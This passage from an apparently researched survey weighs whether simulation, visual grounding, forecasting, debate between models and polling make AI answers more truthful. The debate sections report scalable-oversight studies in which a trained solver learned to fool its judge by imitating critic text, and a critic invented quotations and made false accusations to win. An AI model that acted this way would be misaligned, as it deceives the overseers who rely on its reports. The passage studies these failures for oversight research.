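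Evidence on the models of 2026 is less direct. *PhantomBench* (2026) still found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, although letting a model reason for longer didn't increase it. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases with reasoning off and with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about causes. Switching off reasoning doesn't undo the training behind it, so these comparisons can't show whether that training did harm. Developers can at least offset any such effect. OpenAI had found that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1, but GPT-5-thinking then gave fewer wrong answers than o3 on SimpleQA. Both GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have since been superseded. For a clear answer, the leading developers would need to publish results from before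 and after they train a model to reason.

### Carrying calibration over

The most encouraging evidence of transfer comes from forecasting. After learning from news events, OpenForecaster8B was better calibrated on SimpleQA and on two sets of academic questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, even with no documents to consult. A simple rule could use this better calibration to reduce false statements without teaching the model any science. Chandak and colleagues suggest, for example, replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

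However, the improvement may have little to do with forecasting. Damani and colleagues trained with a very similar reward on questions whose answers were already known, and calibration improved on unfamiliar questions. The improvement could come from scoring a model's confidence, whatever the subject. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with the same reward and the same amount of data, one on forecasts and one on settled facts.

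Transfer was limited even within forecasting. In one of Chandak and colleagues' comparisons, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely improved the model's open-ended forecasts, and training on 20,000 open-ended questions did not improve its yes-or-no forecasts. In their final model, trained on both kinds, the probabilities given to an event happening and to it not happening became less consistent with each other, although the model improved on most of their other logical checks.

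## Do perception and physical experience help a model judge claims?

A reward based on tests or later events depends only on whether an answer turned out to be right. Contact with the physical world could also give a model information it can use to work out the answer. Training on images or video might teach it more about how objects look and behave, which could help even with text-only questions. Inspecting a scene, or running a simulation of it, also gives the model evidence about that particular scene. Researchers have tried both approaches, and the clearest gains so far are on claims about space and simple physics.

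### Learning how the world behaves

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argues that machines should learn as animals do, mostly by watching. Trial and error in the real world is expensive and can be dangerous, so he wants an agent to learn as much as it can from observation. The agent would use what it observes to build a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. It could then plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking one.

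LeCun's design for the world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each observation into a vector, and a predictor P tries to get from the vector for the present, x, to the vector for what comes next, y. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖².

Suppose x is a video frame of a ball rolling towards a sofa. A model that had to predict every pixel of the next frame would use much of its capacity on the carpet. A JEPA can keep the ball's position and speed in the vector and leave out the carpet. But the formula also allows the encoder to give every scene the same vector, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so training has to prevent this.

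The paper became the starting point for a family of JEPA models. Other researchers have trained single models on text, images and video together. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which calls text a "lossy compression of reality", tested whether such a model could predict how a view would change after a movement described in words. The model could do this, mainly because of its general training on the mixed data.

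A video contains evidence that hasn't been shaped by a writer's opinion. But predicting the next view is a different task from judging whether a sentence is true, and LeCun's proposal is about learning and planning. Separate tests are needed to show whether a world model makes a language model's statements more likely to be true.

### What a score in Minecraft measures

*MineDojo*, the virtual world that *Truth Machines* cited as an example of contact with reality, has the same problem. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built it as a set of over 3,000 tasks in the video game Minecraft. For about half of them, such as crafting a gold pickaxe, a program inspects the state of the game and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The rest, such as building a haunted house, have no simple test, so the researchers used a network trained on narrated YouTube videos of the game to score how well a short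 clip of the agent's play matches the written goal.

That score also served as a reward in training. An agent trained with it successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of trials, compared with 48.3% for an agent with a hand-written reward. However, it sheared a sheep in only 12.1% of trials, compared with 52.3% for the agent with the hand-written reward. It laid a carpet in 97.6% of trials, but the network that supplied the reward also estimated this success rate.

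All these figures count completed tasks. The agent never asserts anything, so the figures don't measure how well it would tell true claims from false ones. Some of what it learns would also be wrong outside the game. In Minecraft, for example, a tree stays in the air after a player removes the bottom of its trunk.

### Running a simulation before answering

A physics simulator can be connected more directly to claims in words. In *Mind's Eye*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 which of two baseballs, one heavier than the other, would land first if dropped from the same height. It chose the heavier one. In their system, a small language model turns such a question into code for a scene, the MuJoCo physics engine runs the scene, and a program adds the outcome to the prompt as a hint in words before GPT-3 answers.

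They tested this on 39 kinds of problem about motion, friction, falling and collisions, with 100 questions of each kind.

| | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no worked examples | 24.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3, five worked examples | 38.2% | 84.2% |
| InstructGPT, no worked examples | 50.3% | 84.3% |
| InstructGPT, five worked examples | 68.6% | 99.1% |

The gains are large, but the same physics engine had produced the correct answers, so the hint more or less contained the answer. The experiment mainly measured whether a model could use correct evidence. Even with the hint, GPT-3 answered nearly half the questions incorrectly when it had no worked examples. When the researchers reversed the simulation results, its accuracy fell to 24.6% without examples and 39.6% with them, about what it had scored with no simulation. A simulator, like a retrieved web page, therefore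 helps only if it is right. Physics engines are reliable for colliding marbles, but nobody has a simulator for most of the questions people ask.

Later systems replaced the hand-built engine with a learned one. In *MindJourney* (2025), a world model starts from a photograph and generates views of the scene from other positions. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then uses those views to answer questions. This improved four vision-language models on a test of spatial reasoning without further training. *WorldMind* (2026) has the model reason from the simulation's internal vectors instead of generated pictures.

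A model can appear to reason by simulation without actually doing so. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) examined models that generate intermediate pictures while they reason. Disturbing those pictures had little effect on the results, because ordinary training lets a model reach its answer from the text and ignore the picture. The paper's remedy is to train the model so that its predictions measurably differ with and without the visual content.

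### Words for smells and movements

If text leaves out bodily experience, the gaps should show most in words for sensations and actions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. For "flower", the scales include how exciting the idea is, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

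The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no such shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales that don't directly refer to the senses or movement, such as emotion and concreteness, in 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and in 2 of 20 on movement scales.

Training on images seemed to help. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported a correlation with people's ratings of visual experience of 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and 0.76 for GPT-4, which also learned from images. For foot and leg actions, the correlation rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Across the 18 scales, GPT-4 improved most on those closely related to vision in people's ratings, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement.

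However, the two models differed in much more than image training, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate its effect. The evidence from Google's models is weaker. The same link accounted for only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over the text-only PaLM. Although Gemini had learned from images, it fell short of the level of agreement among humans on every sensory and movement scale.

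The ratings also measure how well a model agrees with people about experience, which is different from how well it judges truth. A model can overrate the torso's role in experiencing a flower without getting any fact about flowers wrong.

### The same model with and without images

Better evidence comes from comparing text-only models with versions that developers trained further on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, all in words. One question is whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than the hips when the hands are behind the back, and another is which of four fruits has the roughest skin.

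| Text-only model → version trained on images | Visual questions | Sound, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 32.6% → 35.3% | 52.4% → 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 31.4% → 35.9% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL | 39.9% → 41.7% | 73.1% → 74.3% |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL | 52.8% → 54.5% | 86.3% → 87.5% |
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |

Images raised the overall score by an average of only 2.3 points. Perhaps more surprisingly, the last column shows that a text-only model with 72 billion parameters did almost as well as people on sound, touch, taste and smell, none of which it had experienced. People evidently write enough about pineapples for a model to learn that they are rough. The models had most trouble with questions that involve rotating a shape or picturing a posture, perhaps because people seldom write about things like the position of their limbs.

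Training on more text can also close part of that gap. Training GPT-4o mini on questions of this kind, without any pictures, raised its score from 58.2% to 79.3%. Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the test, since the trained model got every question about colour attributes right, while people got only 66%. The same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

Image training may also change how well a model uses what it already knows. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on images, on questions about written descriptions of scenes. A description might mention a dog and the question might ask about an animal, so the model had to apply the fact that dogs are animals. An answer counted only if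 the model also answered four decoy questions correctly. The image-trained model did better in six pairs. But when the researchers asked directly about categories, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs scored about the same, and image training had hardly changed how the models arranged the categories internally.

Such pairs can't isolate the effect of pictures, because the second round of training also adds captions and instructions. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training models from the beginning. It kept ordinary text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. The average score on 16 text tests stayed about the same, but the models with multimodal data did better on spatial questions asked entirely in words. Their lead grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters,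 the largest size tested.

The added data still contained words, so *More Than Seeing* (2026) varied the visual content. Pictures again improved spatial reasoning on text-only questions. The gains were less consistent for geometry and physical common sense, where rules and prior knowledge matter more. This is the best evidence that perception can improve how a model judges written claims, but it applies only to a narrow set of them. It also provides little evidence about physical experience, because none of these comparisons gave one copy of a model a robot arm, as Bisk and colleagues' case for experience would require, and then tested what it had learned with written claims.

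### Errors that come from looking

When a claim is about a particular scene, such as how many mugs are on a table, a model with no image can only guess. An image supplies the evidence, but the model may misread it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

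The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. Only 58% of the questions included an image, so the models were wrong at least about twice as often on questions with an image as on questions without one.

The researchers also measured reliability by grouping the questions into sets of four close variants and estimating how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. For Gemini 4 Carbon, reducing the reasoning before the answer lowered this score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. This is probably because the model reasons from what it has extracted from the image, so more reasoning can't recover an object it missed.

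People had the opposite profile. On the larger pool of candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following. People's sense of which questions are easy is therefore a bad guide to when to trust a model's description of a picture. Whether the model hedges may not help either. Kelly and colleagues examined cases where models had failed and found that Claude models hedged in 39% of theirs, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. But nobody counted hedges in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

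The questions overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and many of the images were AI-generated. But models show the same weakness on other tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent failures on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks like counting the separate regions of a drawing, people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Stronger models have come out since, but both results show that visual skill can lag far behind skill with text.

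### History, medicine and law

Images can't settle most of the claims people bring to a language model. An X-ray may show that a bone is broken, but finding out whether a drug prevents deaths over five years requires the records of many patients. A photograph of a contract doesn't show whether a court will enforce it.

Few studies test such subjects directly, and the closest ones show no benefit. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) trained two vision-language models to rely more on what is in an image. One model's score on MMLU, a broad exam that includes history, medicine and law, went from 51.7% to 51.4%, and the other's stayed at about 47.6–47.7%. Their scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, moved by less than 0.2 points. Both models could already process images before the training, so the result shows only that using images better didn't improve their knowledge.

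Training on images can also harm a model's performance on text. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on questions with pictures lowered scores on two sets of text-only math problems, though some methods lowered them less than others.

In the from-scratch experiment, the average score across 16 text tests stayed flat. This suggests that any effect on general knowledge is small, but a gain in one subject could have cancelled out a loss in another. To find out, researchers would need to train two models on the same text, one with pictures and one without, and score separately how well each tells true from false claims in history, medicine and law. They should also measure each model's confidence, because training on pictures could make a model sound surer about things pictures don't show.

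## Does debate between models help a judge find the truth?

When neither tests nor images can settle a claim, a judge has to weigh arguments. A single model arguing its own case can mislead the judge, as the models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval did. Debate adds a second model to attack the first one's case. This helps most when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks and the judge can trust their quotations, and less reliably when the judge can already see all the evidence.

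### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than the models do, picks the winner, and each model's reward depends on winning. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate, so the debate serves mainly to produce a better reward.

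The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose a false answer. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

Suppose the question is why the captain in a story turned the ship back, and the judge hasn't read the story. The first model answers that fuel was low and quotes "The gauge had stood at a quarter since noon." The judge would probably agree on that evidence. The second model answers that the captain wanted to get a sick boy to a doctor, and quotes him as saying, "We've fuel for a month, but his fever won't wait." This refutes the first answer by showing that a quarter of a tank was plenty. The judge can now choose correctly after reading only two sentences of the story.

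The example works only if the judge knows that both quotations are genuine. Otherwise, the first model could invent a line in which the captain admits to lying about the fuel. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

Debate could also settle arguments far too long for a judge to read, because the debaters need to follow only the part they disagree about. Suppose a model states how many primes there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent identifies which one. The first model then splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. This takes about 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

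Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, it identified 88.9%. The agents could reveal only real pixels, so neither could make up evidence.

### What an honest debater has to know

In the prime number example, the opponent has to know which half is wrong, and finding out could take an enormous amount of counting. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory let the honest side compute for an exponential number of steps, which can double each time the problem gets slightly bigger. They designed debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest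 side uses exponentially many.

A dishonest model can also hide an error so well that nobody can find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. The model might support a false conclusion with 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may correctly identify the conclusion as false but be unable to find the wrong step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the opponent a different task. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick one of the smaller claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The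 estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without finding the error, and the prover can object only if it has information about a particular step that the estimator lacks.

This protection makes some true claims harder to establish. An honest estimator can still beat any false argument, but an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts are slightly off. A long chain of steps isn't stable. If each of 100 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right but the estimator estimates 99%, the estimated chance that the whole chain is right falls from 90% to 37%. These results are also limited to players with nearly optimal strategies, and training may not produce such players.

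### What to compare a debate with

In the simplest control, the judge sees the question and the possible answers but no arguments. In another, called consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question the model. Researchers usually choose the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right 50% of the time.

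Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears one side and can't check it. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Real assistants are wrong less often than that on most questions, so beating consultancy is a fairly low bar. To be useful, debate should also make judges more accurate than they would be alone.

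### Stories that the judge had not read

The first clear success came from debates between people. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story and share short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, while the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

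When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 offered less evidence and often repeated it. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judges 40% of the time.

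In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models on the same kind of question. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story.

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
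| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Each question had two possible answers, so the model judges were only guessing when they worked alone. The gain from debate therefore shows how much of the story the debaters passed on. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

The human judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates where they only read the transcript, they answered 65% of the questions with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. When they chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the honest model had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

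### When the judge can see everything

A judge who hasn't read the story needs the debaters for information, much as a model needs a search engine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether debate also helps with reasoning by testing model judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

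Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. But giving the judge the text worked better than any debate about it. Without a hidden text, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered the question alone.

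The same experiments also let the model choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. In consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often than in consultancy, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Using debate to reward models would therefore reinforce fewer of their existing mistakes.

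*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports larger gains with newer models. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it critiqued the solution and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged the solution. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected hardly changed, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not merely more suspicious.

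In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. The judges also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at checking solutions and the judge tests what the critic says. This explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because it is based on only five pairings.

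Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This result fits poorly with the original idea behind debate, that a lie fails because its defender eventually runs out of replies. In these experiments, the judge benefited from a single independent criticism.

### People who already have an opinion

Many people have firm opinions about vaccines, which is rarely true of the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Either two copies of GPT-4o, both with reference sources, debated whether a claim was true or false, or one copy acted as a consultant.

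| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score after (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.335 |

Both groups became about 7 points more accurate after debates. Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. In those cases, only 49% of judgements were still right afterwards.

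Consultancy also raised confidence without improving accuracy. When people with mainstream views began and ended with the wrong answer, their confidence rose by 20.0 points after a consultancy and 9.9 after a debate. After a consultancy, people's stated confidence scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. After a debate, it scored only slightly better than 0.25, because very confident people were still wrong too often.

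A larger experiment used newer debaters and less familiar subjects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

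The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The two groups also started about 10 points apart and finished about 9 apart, and with roughly 100 people in each, the final gap could be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected people's earlier answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked better than consultancy. Confident answers were again more often right. Among participants who read debates about the claim they were judging, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence.

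The results for model judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, and a well-argued falsehood could lead them to a wrong answer.

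A judge can't rely on the debaters' confidence either. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of winning as a debate went on. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, but it should have been 50% because only one side can win. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was 50%, their estimates rose to 57.1% by the end.

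### Does winning reward truth or persuasion?

Training a model to win debates, like training it for approval, risks making it more persuasive instead of more truthful.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 conversations and found the systems more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The systems were also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Their advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts matched an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

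These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because no second expert answered the AI. But rhetoric can also influence judges when both sides speak. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to emphasise the first information the reader had seen. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They made these changes equally often for the true culprit and for an innocent suspect, so guilt doesn't explain the shift.

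Two design choices probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacies or padding.

Khan and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Skill helped a model argue for either answer, but it helped more with the right one. In consultancy, where no opponent responds, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, which suggests that persuasiveness is dangerous mainly when nobody argues back.

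The consultancy half of that comparison is weak because the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out. When half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if every rejection is correct. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debater instead of picking its best drafts. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate.

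Both experiments used stories that the judge couldn't read, but in Khan and colleagues' version the judge could trust the checked quotations. They acknowledge that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no clear link between more persuasive debaters and more accurate judges on the questions without a hidden text. So the reply to the objection is strongest where debaters have to produce evidence that somebody can check.

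### Training a model through debate

Most of these experiments measured the judge's accuracy, but the purpose of debate is to train a model to give truer answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested such training on competition mathematics. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

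Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text imitating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The more important gain was stability, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

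Despite this success, the critic was not always honest. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. This fits the finding that AI persuades people partly through the quantity of information it gives. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the critic from winning this way. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded when the judge rejected them. Debate training can therefore make a model's answers more accurate while also teaching it to argue dishonestly.

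Other results on training are mixed. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* addresses the worry that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. It simulated training by selecting the best of several drafts. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, adding a critic made answers more accurate, but making the critic better at winning added little. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics, in which the solver improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

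Convincing a judge of the truth was hard even in mathematics, where a judge can check more than in most disputes. In a further test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, but the critic improved only slowly. When they trained the same model to classify solutions as right or wrong itself, it became accurate, so the difficulty was mainly in convincing the judge.

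## When many models agree, is the answer more likely to be true?

Unlike debate, polling doesn't depend on a judge, who may be hard to convince even of a correct answer. A developer puts the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and takes the most common answer. This improves accuracy if the models make different mistakes, but current models' errors are often correlated, meaning they tend to get the same questions wrong.

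### What independence is worth

The argument for polling goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Adding more such judges brings the majority's accuracy closer to 100%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further. If all five judges are right on the same 70% of questions, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

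A unanimous verdict is also stronger evidence when the judges err independently. When five independent judges who are each 70% accurate all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If five equally accurate judges always err together, they agree on every question but are right only 70% of the time.

Researchers sometimes convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

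k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached a correct majority on about 94% of the items. The panel was correct on 72.0%, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

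The "right" answers in this test were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. A panel can also be useful even when its number of effective votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for e-commerce data. By the same formula, they were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

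### Five models and five voting rules

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling makes answers more likely to be true when nothing outside the models checks them. They gave five open models, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, four sets of yes-or-no questions: 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 about common sense, 100 about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings.

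The researchers compared five rules for choosing an answer: taking the majority answer, taking the answer given with the highest confidence, weighting votes by confidence, weighting votes by how popular the model expected its answer to be, and a rule called "surprisingly popular". They applied these rules to each model's 25 answers and to all five models' 125 answers together. No rule consistently beat a single answer. The table gives some results for individual models at the more random setting.

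| | Factual: single answer | Factual: majority | Factual: surprisingly popular | Forecasts: single answer | Forecasts: majority | Forecasts: surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 52.6% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 50.1% | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 49.3% | 45.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% | 49.8% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
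| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 52.0% |

On the factual questions, majority voting raised one model's accuracy by about 6 points and another's by about 2, and left the other three almost unchanged. Because there were only 100 questions, each voting result is uncertain by about 8 to 10 points either way.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the forecasts as their clearest negative result, because every rule stayed at chance. But single answers were at chance too, and by Condorcet's formula, a majority vote among any odd number of independent judges who are each right half the time is also right half the time. So the forecasts show that voting could not bring out hidden knowledge, but not that correlated errors were the reason.

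The other two sets also have problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the five models' single answers were right 10% to 28% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, so the selection favoured shared errors. On the common-sense questions, majority voting appeared to lower three models' accuracy by more than 23 points. A drop that large requires many narrow majorities for the wrong answer. But the most common answer changed between the two settings in only 1.5% of cases, which would be surprising if many votes had been close. Those figures may therefore contain a mistake.

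### Predicting the crowd

The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at recognising the truth. When the researchers asked them what percentage of language models would answer "yes", their estimates closely followed the actual votes. Their stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy and about as weakly related to agreement between models, so giving confident answers more weight often just strengthened the popular answer.

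The surprisingly popular rule tries to use such predictions to find an informed minority. Suppose people have to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It isn't; the capital is Harrisburg.) Say that 80% wrongly answer "yes" and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know the right answer, but also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to answer "yes". The average prediction is

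0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Only 80% actually answered "yes", so "no" is more popular than people expected, and the rule correctly picks it.

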